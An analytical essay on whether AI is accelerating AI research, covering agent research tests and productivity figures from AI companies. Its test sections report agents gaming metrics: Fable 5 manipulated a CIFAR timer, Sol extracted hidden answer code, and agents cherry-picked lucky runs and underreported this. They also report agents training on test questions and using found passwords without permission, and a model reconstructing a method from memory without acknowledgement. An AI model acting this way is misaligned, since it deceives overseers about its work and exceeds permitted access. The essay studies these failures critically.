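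| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 100,000-fold (10^5) |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 10^14-fold |

Forethought based its software figure on the human brain, which it estimated performs about 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning. It assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 calculations, so matching the brain's efficiency would bring a 100,000-fold gain. It then multiplied that gain by 10^4 to 10^10, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn.

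The chip figures are firmer. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. If a simple calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could do at most about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so efficiency could rise more than a millionfold. Designs that avoid erasing information might go further. To estimate how much chip production could grow, Forethought multiplied a 100-fold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar panels on Earth, which gives a 300,000-fold increase.

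Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the software estimate deserves particular caution. Nobody knows whether one calculation in a neural network does as much as one in a brain, and the extra factor for beating the brain is little more than a guess. But even if the estimate were a billion times too high, software could still improve a thousandfold. The chip estimates count against Dettmers's claim that GPUs can no longer improve meaningfully, since they allow for a 100-fold gain without any new kind of technology.

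Forethought's figures do not establish how fast progress would be. A trillionfold gain in software would take about 25 years if software improved threefold every year, or one year if it improved tenfold every month. Dettmers is more persuasive about speed, because engineers need years to develop and manufacture a new kind of memory, however much improvement physics allows.

The compute available for experiments also limits the speed of research. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, adding AI researchers soon stops making research faster, but a company can keep making discoveries at the rate its chips allow. That rate depends largely on how small and quick an informative experiment can be. Better AI researchers could shorten the experiments, but would have much less control over how long it takes to build a chip factory or connect a data centre to the grid.

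## Tests of AI agents doing machine learning research

Better AI researchers could make experiments shorter and more informative, but only if they are good at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Most tests of AI agents provide little evidence of this skill, because the agent's task is to raise a fixed score. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but acceptance is weak evidence of quality. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

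### Questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS. Because the papers were not yet public, the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

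One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes much less accurate on new data. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for GPUs, and access to the open web. Each could also start other agents to help and get AI-written reviews of its drafts.

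The agents did nearly all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset finished papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline from five days to six, and asked for clearer writing. This was better than expected, as nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

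But the graders rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. They found a few minor results interesting, but neither paper made real progress on its question. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre".

### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure in the agents' logs. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They also lacked creativity after something went wrong. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but when reviews criticized the design of an experiment, the agents usually added caveats or narrowed their claims instead of designing a better one.

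The agents rarely backtracked from a failing approach. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours arguing that no such alarm was possible. Its grader, Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents also managed their resources badly. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Finally, they lost track of their instructions as the work went on. Both papers exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

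To check whether Opus 4.8 or its software had caused the mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Sol found a dataset with real changes over time, where the first agent had mostly used artificial ones. Otherwise it made many of the same mistakes. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

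None of the agents cheated in any significant way. They dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. In five cases, helper agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught all five.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who conceived the study, already thought that runaway self-improvement was unlikely any time soon. The team disclosed this in the paper and published the reviews and most of the logs so that others could check its interpretation.

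A more serious gap is that no human researcher tried the same questions in six days. The original research took months, and a good doctoral student might also produce a weak paper in that time. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. But lack of time doesn't explain why the Opus agents stopped exploring so early or left so much of their budget unspent.

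### Matching a recent training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a numerically scored test run by Epoch AI. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a post-training technique that improved on a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

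On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of the gain came from steps outside the task's rules. Adjusting for both reduced the figure to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them. A company using such an agent would need people to check each result, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

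Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original result, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole problem. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no trouble getting experiments to run, but current models seem to be worse at the many rounds of adjustment needed to make a new method work well.

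The test's main weakness is that it used a single human invention, which its inventors published because it worked. Many human research projects with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fall well short of it, so Sol's 15% doesn't mean Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's result understates what the underlying model can do.

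### Post-training Luna

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much more impressive result, that GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller and cheaper model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the instructions as brief. Sol had to find the right training settings, choose suitable GPUs, start the training program and check that it was running properly. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that "the automated researcher is pretty close".

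Jason Liu, another OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the settings already existed, because OpenAI had used them to post-train Sol. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the training. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks, but still called it "a huge deal".

Saving about four weeks of expert work is useful, and an AI model contributing to the next product is part of what RSI requires, but people had already made most of the research decisions. OpenAI also published no comparison with a version of Luna post-trained by people, so outsiders can't tell how well Sol did the job. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is more modest than the announcement. It puts Sol below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and Kirgis and colleagues note that Sol's work on Luna appears nowhere in its 81 pages.

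### Training an image classifier in two seconds

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries. In a public contest, entrants try to train a network to 94% accuracy on these pictures as fast as possible, using one GPU. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the research group Fulcrum gave this task to three models. Each model had five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt and no internet access.

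Fable 5 cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. It did so mainly by training on shrunken pictures at first, which is faster, and switching to full-sized ones later. Entrants in a similar contest with larger pictures had used this trick for years, but apparently nobody had used it in the public CIFAR contest. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 couldn't beat the record. Both considered the trick but didn't try it, and Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that an existing solution already included it.

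Fulcrum's timer originally showed a 22.0% improvement for Fable 5, much of which came from gaming the measurement. Fable 5 prepared its training data before the clock started, so that work wasn't timed. It also resubmitted the same program many times to try to get a faster machine, and left the GPU idle for 60 seconds before a timed run to cool it down. The other two models also gamed the timer, though less persistently.

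Fable 5 often used these tricks after it had finished what it considered the real work and an automatic message had told it to keep improving. It called only changes to the training method or the code "genuine", which suggests that it could distinguish them from the tricks. Fulcrum measured the final improvement over 200 runs with the tricks removed, so the 7.6% figure is reliable. But the test was a two-second training run on tiny pictures, which is very different from training a frontier model.

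### Post-training against the clock

In *PostTrainBench*, Ben Rank and colleagues gave agents ten hours on one H100 GPU to post-train a small language model for a particular test, such as competition mathematics. The agents could choose any method and collect their own data. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models.

The developers had far more time and computing power than the agents, but they were building general assistants, while each agent could concentrate on one test. This focus helps explain the agents' best result, in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a small Google model's score to 89% on a test of using software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

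Some agents cheated here too. *PostTrainBench* reports that they trained on the test questions, downloaded models that someone else had already post-trained, or used, without permission, passwords they had found for paid services. The organizers gave any run they caught cheating the untrained model's score. *To Train or To Game*, a critical essay, argues that the test's design encourages cheating because it is often the easiest way to raise the score. That criticism is fair, but a company that told agents to raise a score would face the same problem.

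Agents have beaten experienced people on one group of post-training tasks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and flattery. Public tests measured success, and each trial took about half an hour on one GPU. The best agent methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help. But the researchers had at most eight hours, and the comparison used the agents' best methods rather than typical ones.

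### Why the agents did better on some tasks

Kirgis and colleagues' results fit the simplest explanation, which is that agents do well when there is a score and badly when there isn't. But the agents in Epoch AI's tests had a score and still did badly.

How quickly and precisely a result can be scored probably matters as much as whether it can be scored at all. A CIFAR training run lasts two seconds, so an agent can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work. A trial of a new post-training method takes much longer, and a lucky run can look like a real improvement. Fable 5 also only had to borrow a trick from a neighbouring contest to set its CIFAR record, whereas Epoch AI asked for something new.

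This supports a moderate version of Chollet's premise about environments, that what an agent can achieve depends heavily on where it can try things out and how quickly it learns whether they worked. But the useful environment in these tests was a program that measured results well, which an AI company can build without giving the agent a body.

The failures on open-ended questions are better evidence for the premise about culture, particularly tacit knowledge. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI-written reviews listed many of the same faults as the human graders, but they mixed the fatal ones with many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Experienced researchers can tell which faults are fatal, but may find it hard to write down how.

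Some of the five failures look easier to fix than others. Agents forgot instructions partly because their software condensed the record of a long project, and OpenAI's experience with ARC-AGI-3 showed how much agents can gain from better handling of memory. Better software could also remind an agent how much money and time it has left. Poor judgement and a reluctance to start again would be harder to fix, and they affect the decisions that people still make in AI research.

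It is also unclear how much those decisions affect the speed of progress. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving scores on well-defined measures. If it depends mostly on improving scores, agents like these could speed it up considerably even if they still couldn't write a good paper, though people would still have to choose the measures.

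### Who defines the measure

Cindy Wu objected that defining the measure is most of the work of building general AI. She argued that turning a vague goal into a target that a system can't game requires data and environments, and often expensive repairs later.

Patel listed general measures and answered that pretraining loss is the basis of progress in pretraining, not just a stand-in for it. He also argued that real advances in AI are general, so they show up on many measures at once.

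The CIFAR test gives both of them some support. Its measure is simple, the time taken to reach a minimum accuracy, yet Fable 5 found several ways to game it. Fulcrum had to study the agents' work, count their preparation time and control which machines they used. These are the repairs Wu had in mind. But they worked, and will work again if later entrants try the same tricks, so the effort of repairing a measure may be small relative to the number of experiments that rely on it.

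Fulcrum expects the effort required to rise with the complexity of the task. It argues that rules without loopholes would be very difficult to write for a project as large as training a frontier model, and that agents tend to satisfy the letter of a rule in the least impressive way available. It considers this tendency one of the main barriers to RSI. The many measures Patel points to offer partial protection, because a trick that works on one test will often fail on the others. They would not help much against an agent that reran its experiments and picked the luckiest results on every test.

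Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR was trying to measure how long a task Sol could complete, based on the time a human would need. After discarding the cheating attempts, it estimated 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, according to R&D World. METR didn't consider this measurement reliable, but it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

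An AI system that could design good measures itself would largely answer Wu's argument. In METR's November tests, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new evaluations (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

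AI reviewers might be another source of measures. If they can reliably tell good research from bad, a company could train models to produce work the reviewers approve of. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the reviewer that the agents consulted most never accepted a draft. It was right each time, but both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether it would have recognized a good one.

### How old the tested models are

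Newer models have since overtaken all the models used in these tests. The best-known *PostTrainBench* figures come from agents of the Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 generation. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in Kirgis and colleagues' study, first became available to selected partners on June 26, 2026. By December the leading models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two steps on from the Fable 5 and Sol that Epoch AI tested.

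The size of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Sol depends on the measure. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 166 for Astra and 162 for Sol. That four-point difference is a little less than a model gains when software efficiency doubles, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. But the two models were very far apart on ARC-AGI-3, so there can be a large difference in a particular ability even when the difference in the index is modest.

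A newer model can also make a clear difference to research whose progress is measured by a score. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study was a small pilot, and because people directed the work, it doesn't show that Fable 5 could have done it alone.

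The little evidence on open-ended work by later models is less encouraging. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, November 2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine learning problems that required agents to devise their own experiments and measures. The models had only 12 hours, so the result may reflect their ability to do quick research more than their ability to carry out long projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

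## How much AI has sped up work at AI companies

AI companies use these models in their own research every day, with people making up for the weaknesses that the tests exposed. Company records might therefore show a speedup that tests of unaided agents miss. Some of the figures in those records are very large, but the largest are the least informative about an intelligence explosion.

### From more code to faster progress

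Companies can easily count the code their engineers produce, but researcher productivity, the amount of useful research a person completes in a day, is harder to measure. Both matter to an intelligence explosion only through their effect on the rate of AI progress, meaning how fast a company's best models improve. A single doubling of that rate last year, with no increase since, would not be an explosion, because an explosion requires the rate to keep rising.

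A large gain in one of these quantities can produce a much smaller gain in the next. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, and when code becomes easier to write, people write more of it, including code that wasn't worth writing before. More productive researchers still have to share the company's computing power for experiments. Companies also keep increasing the computing power they use for training, so better software is only one source of better models.

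A simple calculation shows how large the loss might be. Suppose that thinking and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, that software and growth in training compute used to contribute equally to overall progress, and that neither kind of computing power grows any faster than before. Software progress then speeds up by the square root of the gain in productivity, and overall progress by the average of that figure and 1:

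| Gain in researcher productivity | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation in reverse. Cotra estimates that for overall progress to double without faster growth in training compute, software would have to improve two to three times as fast and researchers be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the doubled pace for several months might take a tenfold gain in productivity.

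### Anthropic's own figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counted the lines it could trace to Claude. It considers the result conservative, partly because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

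Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to write them. But Anthropic presumably wouldn't have given anyone four years to do the job, so counting it as four years saved would exaggerate its value.

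In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and its own survey has separate questions about working faster and producing more value. In a May review, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

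Controlled trials have the opposite bias. In one, METR pays open-source developers $50 an hour to do some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and that 30–50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore misses many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

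Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is much worse at choosing goals than at carrying out experiments. It tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a real working session. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion was rated better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Such advice could help a researcher who is about to make a mistake, but the researcher would have to recognize when to follow it.

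Claude agents have also run a whole project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

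In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which were therefore rating their own contribution. The share can also rise without people handing over any of their work. If people led 100 projects in both months and AI took on 35 extra ones in August, AI would lead 26% of the total.

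Also in August, Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, though the company didn't yet believe it was twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed further gains.

The figures for code had grown again by September, according to Anthropic's filing for its share sale. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports the filing's claims that Claude wrote over 90% of that month's code contributions and that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If this measure is comparable with the earlier one, code per engineer grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, but there is no sign that Anthropic's research sped up nearly as much.

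Even the code that Claude didn't write has grown by an implausible amount. If it was just under a tenth of a total that had grown 45-fold, it was about four and a half times all the code an engineer contributed in 2024. People probably weren't typing that much more by hand, so other software may have generated a good deal of it.

### Ordinary programmers

Studies of other programmers support the idea that gains in code are lost before they reach finished products. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double per developer, and the firm didn't later reverse a larger share of them, so the extra changes probably weren't much worse than the old ones. But developers told to double their output can also split the same work into more requests.

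MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

Those two numbers fit Amdahl's law if coding made up about 36% of the work of releasing software and the rest took as long as before. If that also held at Anthropic, eight times as much code would make research about 1.46 times as fast, and 45 times as much would make it 1.54 times as fast. The real gains are probably larger, since Claude also runs experiments and tracks down faults, but the difference between eight and 45 times as much code might still hardly affect the speed of research.

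Anthropic has run into one such bottleneck because its people struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude now reviews every proposed change first. The company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. AI can therefore ease some of the bottlenecks it creates, but a reviewer that misses about two thirds of such bugs can't replace people yet.

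Anthropic also argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because each person could direct far more work. This doesn't follow, because handing everything except direction-setting to AI would bring one large gain. For the gain to compound, each new model would have to take over more of the remaining work or help people choose directions faster.

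### METR's assessment

The best evidence on the rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

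Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models gained roughly two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. A steady climb on this index already reflects exponential growth in computing power and efficiency, so a steeper climb is a real change of pace. How much steeper it has become depends on the analysis:

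| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later rise look bigger than it was. METR suggests that the figure across all developers is lower either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are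 less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer unreleased models don't fit the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace, though one could argue for that view from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

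METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, a company now progressing at twice its old rate would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

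In informal Slack polls in October, employees reported on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain is compatible with a doubled rate of progress, as the table of productivity gains shows. But the poll answers and the weights behind that table are both guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence.

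METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The assessment mainly concerns tasks with clear answers, so the gains may not carry over to the kind of open-ended research that agents have done badly on in tests.

### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between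 capabilities and safety.

Anthropic's August report publicly put the speed-up below two, although a company selling shares might want a more impressive number. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just under two and that the company thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not looking for this result.

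The exact figure matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic meets it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is the plausible cause. In its share documents, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the published version as showing that Anthropic has already met it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

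### More thinking or more experiments

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use computing power to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to:

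labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, the exponents imply that labour accounts for 55% of the gain and experiment compute for 45%. Multiplying labour's 55% by METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half.

Tadepalli's argument doesn't change the size of the acceleration, but it does suggest that AI could not have produced all of it on a fixed stock of chips, as a software-only explosion would require. The strength of the argument depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added.

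Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes instead that the growth of labour accelerated while the growth of computing power didn't. In that case, METR's finding is strong evidence against critics who think that a shortage of experiments makes extra thinking nearly useless. For example, if thinking and experiment compute have equal weight and their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, even unlimited thinking could at most double the pace of software progress, but Cotra calculates that the pace increased two- to threefold. Davidson still thinks that computing power could become a bottleneck later, and always considered that version of the objection more plausible. If Tadepalli is right, METR's finding is weaker evidence than Davidson allows against the claim that extra thinking is nearly useless, because Anthropic's researchers had more experiments as well as more thinking.

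### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed that to more computing power and organizational investment.

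In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate.

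Kavukcuoglu and the October report could both be right. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help may be keeping progress steady on DeepMind's index, which would otherwise have started to flatten. More frequent releases don't prove that progress has sped up, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. AI may also have begun to matter more at DeepMind during the autumn. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, even one the company keeps itself.

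The two companies may also really differ. Anthropic might use AI more effectively, or have had more easy improvements left to find.

### Counting discoveries

In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Unlike companies' answers about how fast they work, these records don't depend on anyone's estimate of their own productivity.

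Algorithm discovery is the closest of these fields to AI research. In the other two, one very capable model can produce a burst of results even if its successor takes just as long to build. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to secure important systems. This large jump in the rate of discovery shows that the model was useful, but it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic can build a better one.

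### A faster pace or a rising one

Most of these figures are consistent with either steady progress or acceleration. The volume of code, AI's share of it, the figures from staff polls and the estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work could all rise while models kept improving at the same rate. DeepMind's index fits steady progress, and the study of software releases suggests how progress could stay steady while AI writes most of the code.

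Anthropic's index is consistent with its models improving faster than before, but it is much weaker evidence that the pace is still rising. METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, and the result would be the same whether the pace rose once or kept rising throughout the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and a limit might become obvious only when a company reaches it.

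Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks METR's finding is strong evidence for the first step and weaker evidence for the third, but that a shortage of computing power could still limit the second. He therefore now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

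Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a similar projection by Benjamin Todd, who extends Anthropic's figures on automation and projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both projections assume that the work humans still do will be about as easy to automate as the work AI already does. Anthropic's tests of research judgement give some reason to doubt that, although the scores are rising.

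The next few models should help distinguish these possibilities. Anthropic's index should keep climbing at about its present rate if AI raised the pace only once, and faster if AI's contribution is compounding. But Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of the underlying tests, so the index may become less reliable just as the difference begins to show.
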